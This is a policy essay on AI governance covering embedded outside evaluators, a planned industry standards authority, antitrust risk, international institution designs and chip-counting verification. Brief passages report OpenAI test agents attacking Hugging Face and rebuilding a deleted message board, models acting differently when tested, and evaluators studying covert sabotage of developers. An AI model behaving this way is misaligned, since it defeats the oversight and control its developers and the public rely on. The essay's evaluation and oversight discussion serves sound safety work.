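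The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, published ten principles for AI on 4 December at a reception given by King Charles. It developed them with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. According to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), one principle is that prudence at the frontier is common sense, and the foundation does not intend the list to prescribe a regulatory system. A company could endorse all ten principles without changing any of its release dates.

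### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test models mainly in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do serious damage during internal deployment, long before outsiders see it. Much also depends on the company's own precautions, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo does this kind of work itself, so it gains if developers agree. But the attack on Hugging Face supports its argument, because the agents involved were still in testing.

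Anthropic gave the first such team access on 15 October. Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require cuts in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute those cuts without revealing what they contained.

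METR has the highest of three levels of access. Like METR, evaluators at the middle level can publish without approval, but they receive less information. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

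These terms are more generous than the companies first wanted. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

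OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether its models could secretly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
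- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is the fourth evaluator.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. One condition that supports his argument is that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, but readers would not know whether the missing information mattered.

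Anthropic has embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has a more limited version. Each company chooses its own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it assesses, but it also mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If both deals go ahead, Hugging Face's owner would have a stake in Anthropic.

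Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an agency that can give the bank orders, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Examiners at different banks also report to the same agency, which can compare their findings. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team works in isolation, and that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material. The Indian Express reports that the negotiators discussed barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

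The companies have a legitimate reason for this secrecy, because an evaluator who moved between rivals could carry valuable methods with them. But METR is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it presumably cannot compare its confidential findings about the two. To address this, every embedded team could answer the same short list of questions, such as which outside testers the company uses and whether any agent has escaped from a test. A separate analyst could compare the answers without seeing any model's design.

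### The planned standards authority

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published the original proposal on 14 July 2026. He wanted a US standards body to test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Developers would submit each model up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. Industry would provide most of the funding, and independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats.

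The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within about a day. Amodei agreed that models needed outside review but, according to TechCentral, he had argued in June for a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with legal power to block unsafe models.

AISI estimates that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles every 4.2 months, or grows by about 18% in 30 days. A developer that waits a month while its rivals do not would fall behind by roughly that much. It would fall behind by less if the review ran alongside other preparations for release, or if rivals had to wait too.

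Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop an earlier, public version of the plan, a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Claims Journal reported in July. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, the White House had drafted an executive order, but the proposal stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

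The three companies then decided to continue without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed on 24 September. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李 lists four functions under discussion:

- supporting tests by outside evaluators before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
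- specifying how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- certifying auditing firms and individual auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the government's testing centre. Some members thought that CAISI lacked the resources to keep up.

SAFA does not appear to have launched. The companies hoped to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and none seems to have announced a launch by early December. A news aggregator's claim that it launched in October therefore looks mistaken, perhaps because the planning was already public by then.

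### What a voluntary body would lack

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. It is private and funded by the industry, but its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

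US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. FINRA can demand records and testimony from its members, and a firm it expels generally cannot stay in the business. The SEC supervises FINRA and approves most of its new rules after inviting public comment. A member that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

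| | FINRA | A purely voluntary body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | In effect compulsory | Developers can stay out or leave |
| Information | It can demand records and testimony from members | Members hand over what they have agreed to |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | Loss of membership, plus any penalties members accept by contract |
| New rules | The SEC reviews and usually has to approve them | The body decides |
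| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | Internal, or an ordinary lawsuit |

Contracts could fill some of these gaps. Developers could sign an agreement that allowed inspections and imposed fines, and a court could enforce it. But a developer could refuse to sign, or leave when the rules became expensive. Stan notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

Self-regulation has had mixed results in other industries. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and circulates incident reports. It has a good reputation, but a government regulator backs it and the industry's shared insurer takes its ratings into account. Chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, originally without such backing. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King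 and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. Firms with poor records may have joined to improve their image.

SAFA would be closer to the chemical programme unless someone outside it gave developers a reason to follow its standards. For instance, governments could buy only certified models, or insurers could charge more for uncertified ones. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute proposes to contribute expertise to industry-wide standards but says it does not seek to impose requirements.

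### Expertise and capture

The best argument for industry standards is that the companies have most of the experts and can move faster than a legislature. They also have the computers for large-scale testing, and Hassabis argues that a testing body would need substantial funding to attract first-rate staff. In the three months after his proposal, Congress passed no AI safety law, while Anthropic went from no embedded evaluators to six.

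The same dependence on industry makes capture likely. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by former AI officials from two US agencies and a technology policy specialist, compares companies that pay for their own evaluators to banks that paid for credit ratings before 2008. A rating agency that was too strict could lose the bank's business. FINRA tries to prevent capture by giving public representatives more seats on its board than industry, but critics worry that those representatives can acquire conflicts of interest too.

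The article recommends separating three functions from the start: defining what counts as "safe" and "tested", providing shared testing tools, and evaluation. Funders outside the industry would pay for the definitions. AI companies could pay for the tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an existing engineering body. Under the reported plan for SAFA, by contrast, three developers are helping to decide who will write the standards for their own models. The recommendation is sound, but neutral funding may be hard to find, and many of the people able to write good standards work for the companies or hope to.

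The choice of advisers shows how scarce independent experts are. According to 李, the working group was considering Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a scientific adviser. The group had not contacted everyone on its list, and she may never take the post. If she did, she would advise the body that certifies auditors while running an evaluator that needed certification.

The Council on Foreign Relations raises other problems that a good board would not solve. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. European and Asian governments would hesitate to accept standards from an American body that its own industry funds. A certificate also describes a model only as it was when tested, and developers keep changing their models afterwards.

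### The charge of a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his biggest competitors writing them. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but fixed testing costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If testing cost $10 million per model, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of it on each model, while one with $250 million would spend 4%.

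Developers of open models also have reason to worry that they may later face rules written by others. 李 reports that SAFA's first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many open-model developers, although its standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. For example, if a standard required developers to monitor how people used their models and withdraw them after an incident, OpenAI could comply, but a company that had published its model's weights could not.

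Something similar happened in the building industry in 1980, when a US standards association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Steel producers paid for about 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to give the steel producers immunity from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from acting together to restrain trade.

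A promise to slow down would be legally riskier than a testing standard. Courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards against their effect on competition, but they treat agreements to limit output much more severely, and good intentions are not a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. A court could likewise reject a safety argument for delaying all new models by three months, even if every participant sincerely feared a disaster.

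FINRA's model also offers some antitrust protection. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions did not violate antitrust law, because Congress had given the SEC authority over them. SAFA would lack this protection because no government agency would supervise it. The developers could ask Congress for an exemption, which would probably come with public oversight. Or they could invite smaller rivals and open-model developers to help write the standards, which would weaken the case that SAFA existed to exclude them.

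Some companies do not want to slow down. In September, Nvidia's Huang called other executives' warnings "irresponsible" and said that predictions of human extinction had no basis in science, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown and said Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns. But a delay by one company, like the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, does little about combined effects. Nvidia makes money when developers build faster, but it helped develop the Ditchley principles, which say that developers must address "potential existential risks", according to Gulf News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles*.

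### Common tests and combined effects

Most of SAFA's planned work concerns one model or one company at a time, but two of its functions could reveal combined effects. If every member reported incidents in the same format, SAFA could notice when several had the same problem. A register of certified auditors could show which developers relied on the same testing firm, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did with Irregular. SAFA would still have to assign someone to look for these patterns, and the reported plan doesn't include this.

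Common tests would make models easier to compare, but they could also become a shared weakness, like the single model in the file-screening example. If five developers' models all had the same dangerous ability and the common test missed it, nobody would notice. SAFA could reduce this risk by setting a minimum standard while requiring each developer to commission a different evaluator, if the evaluators could warn one another.

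Combining many firms' records was hard even in finance. On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Regulators needed almost five months to publish a full reconstruction because order records were scattered across many exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to create a single record of the whole market, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. Brokers already had to belong to FINRA, which could demand their records, but combining the data still took a government order.

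An equivalent for AI would record which hospitals, banks and power companies depend on which models. Much of this information is in developers' customer lists, which they are unlikely to share with a body that their rivals help run. Anthropic keeps customer data even from METR. Firms that build products on a model may also be the only ones who know who the final users are.

Even if developers pooled the information, they could do little about shared faults, the largest risk it revealed. Nagaraj and Lee propose limiting how many firms depend on one model, but no developer has a commercial reason to turn customers away. If several developers agreed on how many hospitals each could supply, they would be dividing the market among themselves, which is one of the clearest violations of antitrust law. A government would have to set the limit.

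## What could an international body do, and should there be one or several?

A government that limited how many hospitals could depend on one model would protect only its own hospitals. A fault in that model could still spread through other countries' health systems, and a developer that disliked the rules could move its most sensitive work abroad. Governments and researchers have therefore proposed several kinds of international body for AI.

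*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes eight jobs international bodies could do. Four involve research and technology: studying AI safety, building agreement about risks and opportunities, developing frontier models, and giving more countries access to them. The other four involve rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, checking compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. Some of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI at the time.

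One organisation would not have to do all eight. Existing institutions in climate science, nuclear energy, particle physics and banking suggest four different designs.

### Four designs

A scientific panel would be the easiest to create. Scientists on the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, review published studies, and the panel does no research of its own. Governments then approve the summary line by line, making only changes that fit the underlying science. For one recent report, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers.

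Ho and colleagues warn that an AI panel would have much less research to review, and no established discipline like climate science to protect it from politics. It would also work mostly from published material, so it would learn about an unreleased model only if the developer chose to mention it. The panel could not order anyone to count the hospitals that depend on one supplier, though it could publicise the number if somebody had already counted them.

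An international AI agency could find out more by inspecting large data centres and checking what developers had reported about their training runs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does similar work under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors take measurements, seal containers and install cameras. If a country cheats, the IAEA's board can refer it to the UN Security Council.

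The main difficulty is that an AI agency would have to start by inspecting the most powerful countries, because the United States and China hold most of the known large-scale compute. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, does not oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept inspections. Countries can also leave such a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

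There are gentler ways to check compliance. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Or an international body could audit national regulators and leave them to oversee the companies, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. Countries can close their airspace to flights from places that fall short of the organization's standards, and Ho and colleagues suggest that they could refuse AI products on the same basis.

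A joint laboratory would do research instead of checking on others. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lets its members share machines that none of them would build alone. An AI version could give every major model the same test and measure how often they all made the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues did with public models. But developers would have to supply those models, and the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from companies where they could do more good. If it also built frontier models, it would increase the number of competitors unless some existing projects closed or joined it.

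Ho and colleagues also discuss a collaborative that would obtain advanced AI for countries that lack it, much as Gavi, an international partnership, does with vaccines. Countries could receive access in return for accepting safety rules. The collaborative's experts could also use the best models to find and repair software flaws before criminals had equally good tools. However, a model that can find those flaws can also help attackers, and the collaborative would give more people access to it.

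The last design would coordinate national supervisors, as the Financial Stability Board does in finance. An AI equivalent could bring together the EU AI Office, China's internet regulator, Australia's planned regulator and others. If incidents in three countries involved the same testing contractor, the regulators could find this by comparing reports, and each could then act in its own jurisdiction.

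This design is the best suited to overseeing combined effects, because its main task would be comparing what different supervisors know. But its members could share only the information they had. The US and British testing institutes cannot demand information from developers, so they might have little to contribute about the companies that matter most. Supervisors would also need agreements allowing them to exchange confidential records, as bank supervisors already have.

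| Design | What it would see | Could it compel information? | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Published research and whatever developers volunteer | No | Warn governments and the public |
| Inspectorate | Large data centres and training runs in member countries | Yes, if a treaty allowed it | Report violations; members would impose any penalties |
| Joint laboratory | Its own research and the models it could obtain | No | Compare models; develop safeguards |
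| Council of supervisors | Whatever national supervisors can collect and share | Only through its members | Find patterns across countries; coordinate members' actions |

### What exists already

The scientific panel is the only one of these designs that already exists for AI on a global scale. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and no power to regulate. It published its first findings on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's *Preliminary Report* includes a warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

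The panel also publishes short briefs between its annual reports. The first, on 21 September, covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on it to show how persistent the agents were. OpenAI deleted their message board and rebuilt the service they had relied on, but a few days after testing resumed they had set up another board. Publishing the brief within two months was fast for a UN body, but the panel was explaining an incident that OpenAI had already found and contained.

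The *International AI Safety Report* does similar work outside the UN. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. Bengio also helped introduce the UN panel's preliminary report. Sharing an expert is sensible when experts are scarce, but it means the two reports are not fully independent.

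Governments have also linked their AI institutes. The network's ten founding members, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya but not China, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Members have jointly tested models in several languages, which helps show whether a safeguard that works in English also works in Swahili. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It could become a council of supervisors, but most of its members are scientific bodies without regulatory powers.

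### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They want companies to be required to test models before release and to give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider creating a body to set standards, verify compliance and convene countries when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

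That body would combine the jobs of an inspectorate and a council of supervisors, which made this the most ambitious proposal of the autumn. Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore supported it, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed when the Dutch government published the statement. British prime minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker his own global agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

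The United States and China have already held a first dialogue on AI, which took place in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

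Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened restrictions on technology exports to China. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, dates the next round of the AI dialogue to 27 November. It is unclear whether that round took place.

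An alert channel between the two governments could be valuable in an emergency. If an escaped agent began attacking Chinese networks, a quick message from Washington might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But Washington would first have to know about the attack, and it could be as slow to find out as Australia was with the Medicare breach, because US federal law has no general rule requiring developers to report such incidents.

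On 9 November, France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting Paris Call commits its signatories to developing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The first to sign were six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Cohere also signed, although its chief executive had accused some of the same companies of forming a cartel. Smaller developers may find it easier to accept safety rules when governments are involved.

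Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The companies that signed promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks a means of enforcement, and it sets no common limit on acceptable risk. Two weeks later, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed, and argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to sell in a market. Such a condition would give the declaration some force, but the signatories have not adopted one.

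UN secretary-general António Guterres made the last major appeal of the autumn in Barbados on 23 November, asking countries to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also wanted more openness about near misses, so that countries could learn from one another's mistakes.

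Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the one-year goal. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as saying that the summit itself called for countries to "begin discussions". Many participants had a different priority. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes a proposal for regional pools of AI chips that would give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. Countries with hardly any compute will probably want more before they negotiate limits on it.

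### Checking compliance by counting chips

Any agreement to limit frontier development would need a way to catch cheating. Most proposals start with hardware because chips, unlike a model's weights, can't be copied in secret. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML dominate the supply of advanced chips, so their sales records could show who owns most of them. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips also needs more than 100 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide from a power company.

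Counting the chips sets an upper limit on what their owner can do. Suppose that an agreement requires developers to declare any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and that each chip performs 10^15 operations per second at full speed. If the chips average 25% of that speed, a developer that wants to finish the run within a year needs at least:

10^26 / (0.25 × 10^15 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 12,700 chips

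An owner of 2,000 chips can't do it in that time. An owner of 100,000 could do it in about 46 days, but only an inspection could show whether the owner is doing so or using all the chips to answer customers' questions.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking what AI developers train. Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on, and developers would keep a log of their training. An inspector would take a sample of chips and repeat a small part of the computation to see whether the records matched the log. A developer hiding a training run would find it hard to produce a false log that passed inspection.

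The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose that a country has a million chips and somebody is secretly using 12,700 of them, or about 1.27%. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random, the probability that they pick at least one of the guilty ones is:

1 − (1 − 0.0127)^300 ≈ 98%

This assumes that inspecting a chip used to break the rules always reveals the violation, and that the inspectors' list of chips is complete. If the developer smuggled in its chips, they are not on the list, and the probability of detection is zero. Concentrated chip production helps mainly because inspectors would find it much harder to keep a complete list if 50 companies made suitable chips.

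Ho and colleagues expect countries to worry that inspectors will learn their secrets. They suggest that automated monitoring could check large training runs without revealing much about them. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles is an older precedent. American inspectors spent years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Both could examine what left the factories without seeing how workers built it. Checking an AI data centre is harder, because inspectors at the gate would not see a prohibited training run.

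Better algorithms would gradually defeat this system. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the number of years until a result needs only a tenth of the compute is:

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1

This is close to the tenfold fall every two years that Ho and colleagues cite. The table shows how such a fall would affect the inspections in the example if the country still had a million chips of the same speed.

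| Years from now | Operations needed for the same result | Chips needed to finish in a year | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 12,700 | 98% |
| 2.1 | 10^25 | 1,270 | 32% |
| 4.2 | 10^24 | 127 | 4% |

Inspectors could respond by examining ten times as many chips every 2.1 years. The agreement would also have to lower its threshold at the same rate, or the run would soon be legal. After four years, the agreement would cover anyone with a little over a hundred chips, including many universities and ordinary companies. Faster chips would make the problem worse.

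Compute limits are therefore mainly a way to gain time. If only a few developers can reach a dangerous capability at first, everyone else has about two years before it becomes ten times cheaper. If the capability is finding software flaws, for example, software companies could use that time to fix them. But people who modify open-weight models would avoid the limit from the start.

Chip counts also reveal little about most combined effects. An inspectorate with a perfect list of chips would know who could train the next frontier model, which bears directly on racing, but not how many hospitals used the current one or whether rival models made the same mistakes.

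### One centre or several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of other international agreements. They use "centralisation" to mean putting the oversight of a set of AI issues under a single global institution. World trade is highly centralised, while environmental policy is divided among hundreds of treaties.

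The first argument for a single international body is that it would have authority. Governments drafting environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of conflicting with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Without a body that has this kind of authority, separate agreements can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to amend the treaty. Something similar could happen in AI if a competition regulator urged developers to publish their models' weights while a safety regulator was trying to keep dangerous models from spreading.

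A single body would also be cheaper to take part in. Small countries and charities cannot send experts to every meeting. In the autumn of 2026, a government that wanted to follow AI diplomacy closely needed people in New York, Paris, Shenzhen and Bridgetown within about nine weeks. Each separate organisation also has to hire its own machine-learning specialists.

However, large institutions are slow to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. If AI algorithms became three times more efficient every year during a 91-month negotiation, the compute needed for a given result would fall by a factor of about 4,000, and any compute threshold in the first draft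 would be useless by the time the agreement was signed.

A single central body can also fail badly. Companies that want to influence it need to lobby only one organisation. If it performs poorly but survives, governments may point to it as a reason not to create anything better. Cihon and colleagues conclude that locking in a badly designed institution could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They think good design can reduce the risk, for example by making an agreement expire unless members renew it.

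There is also a trade-off between how many countries join and how much they promise. Negotiators wanted the United States in the Paris Agreement, so they avoided most legally binding obligations, which would have needed the Senate's approval. The Paris Call involved the same trade-off, since strict limits on risk would have answered CeSIA's criticism but might have reduced the number of signatures.

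The alternative is polycentric governance, in which several partly independent authorities oversee the same problem. The political economist Elinor Ostrom argued that they can start working at different scales without waiting for a global agreement, and can learn from one another's experiments. Governments are already trying different approaches to AI, and others can copy whichever work. California requires reports on internal deployment, the EU can withdraw a model from its market, and China keeps a register that links many apps to the models behind them.

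Supporters add that a group of authorities fails completely only if all its members fail at once, but this is true only when one correct warning is enough to protect everyone. In that case, if five authorities each have an independent 20% chance of misjudging a dangerous model, the probability of failure is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. But if one mistaken approval is enough for a developer to publish the weights to the whole world, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

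Having several authorities is therefore much better for noticing dangers than for preventing irreversible releases. The advantage also shrinks if they all use the same tests, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

When there are several authorities, companies and governments can also choose the one that suits them best, a practice known as forum shopping. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from one international body to another, and eventually to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. But campaigners against landmines used the same tactic when talks in one forum stalled, and obtained a treaty banning the weapons in another. Cihon and colleagues think forum shopping could help or hurt AI governance.

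They recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps without being told to. By late 2026 the record was mixed. The Paris Call explicitly built on the September statement, and four countries signed both. But no one had taken on combining incident reports from around the world, though several governments had said they wanted this done. Separate bodies can eventually coordinate themselves, but the many trade agreements that became part of the WTO took decades to do so.

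One compromise would be to centralise information and leave enforcement to national authorities. The Global AI Observatory that Mulgan and colleagues proposed would centralise the information. This arrangement would avoid creating one body with the power to stop everyone's work, but a developer could still publish a model from the most permissive country.

### The danger of a body that sees everything

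Even a body that only collected information would attract spies, and some of them might join its staff. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of this, and the UN replaced the inspection body later that year.

Dividing the information between offices would limit the damage. One office could keep the list of chips and another could receive incident reports. Neither would need to know how a developer designed its models. Someone would still have to combine the records to find connections between firms, but would often need only company names and fault types.

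A larger worry is that if an international agency could also decide who was allowed to train frontier models, a government or company that gained control of it could protect its own lead and hold back everyone else. Courts, open records and limited terms of office would reduce this risk, as they do for national regulators. But no electorate could vote out a world agency the way citizens can vote out a national government that abuses its regulator.

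Leaving things as they are also concentrates power. Guterres said in Barbados that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and that only two countries and a few companies had the capacity to weaponise AI. An agency that answered to many governments could give other countries some influence. Whether it would reduce or increase the concentration of power depends mostly on who appoints its leaders and what they can do without permission.

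### The case against any such body

The US government opposes global regulation of AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel, which can only publish reports.

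The argument for this position is serious. Global negotiations are slow, and a rule that looked sensible in 2026 could hold back useful research for years. The United States would also have to give up more than anyone else, because it holds most of the known compute. If an inspected country obeyed a limit and a rival secretly ignored it, the result could be worse than having no agreement. Cihon and colleagues accept part of this argument, suggesting that the real obstacle may be rivalry between states, which a new institution would not remove. The WTO and the World Bank became powerful with American support.

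Some people who want a slower pace are also doubtful. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in September called for cooperation between countries, described the stronger forms of global agreement as unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that rivals have inspected each other before, under the 1987 missile treaty. That treaty lasted three decades but collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violating it.

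American policy is less absolute in practice than Trump's statement suggests. His administration agreed to an incident channel with China and wants to exchange testing methods. According to Minval Politika's *Трамп и Си обсудили ограничения на применение искусственного интеллекта в военных целях*, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xi also urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Both governments seem willing to make narrow agreements with each other while staying out of broader ones. These narrow agreements could reduce the risk of an unintended war, but they would give other countries little information about the models their hospitals and banks depend on.

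Other countries could go ahead without them. Ho and colleagues note that a club of like-minded countries can decide faster than the whole world, but may find it harder to recruit other countries later. A club that included the EU could demand information and outside tests from any developer that wanted to sell there. This would cover most American companies, but not models that a developer never releases.

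A club could also use the hardware supply chain as leverage, though this would be risky. The Netherlands, home to the chipmaking-machine manufacturer ASML, signed both the September statement and the Paris Call. It already restricts exports of some ASML machines to China, in line with American policy. Using the same power to enforce limits on American developers would mean withholding machines from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their chips, and would almost certainly provoke the United States to retaliate.

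A UN agency that wanted to count chips would also have difficulty in Taiwan, which is not a UN member and which China claims as its territory. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that involves the United States, even though Taiwan lost its seat at the agency in the early 1970s. An AI inspectorate would need a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories, which make most of the world's advanced chips, and both the United States and China would have to tolerate it.
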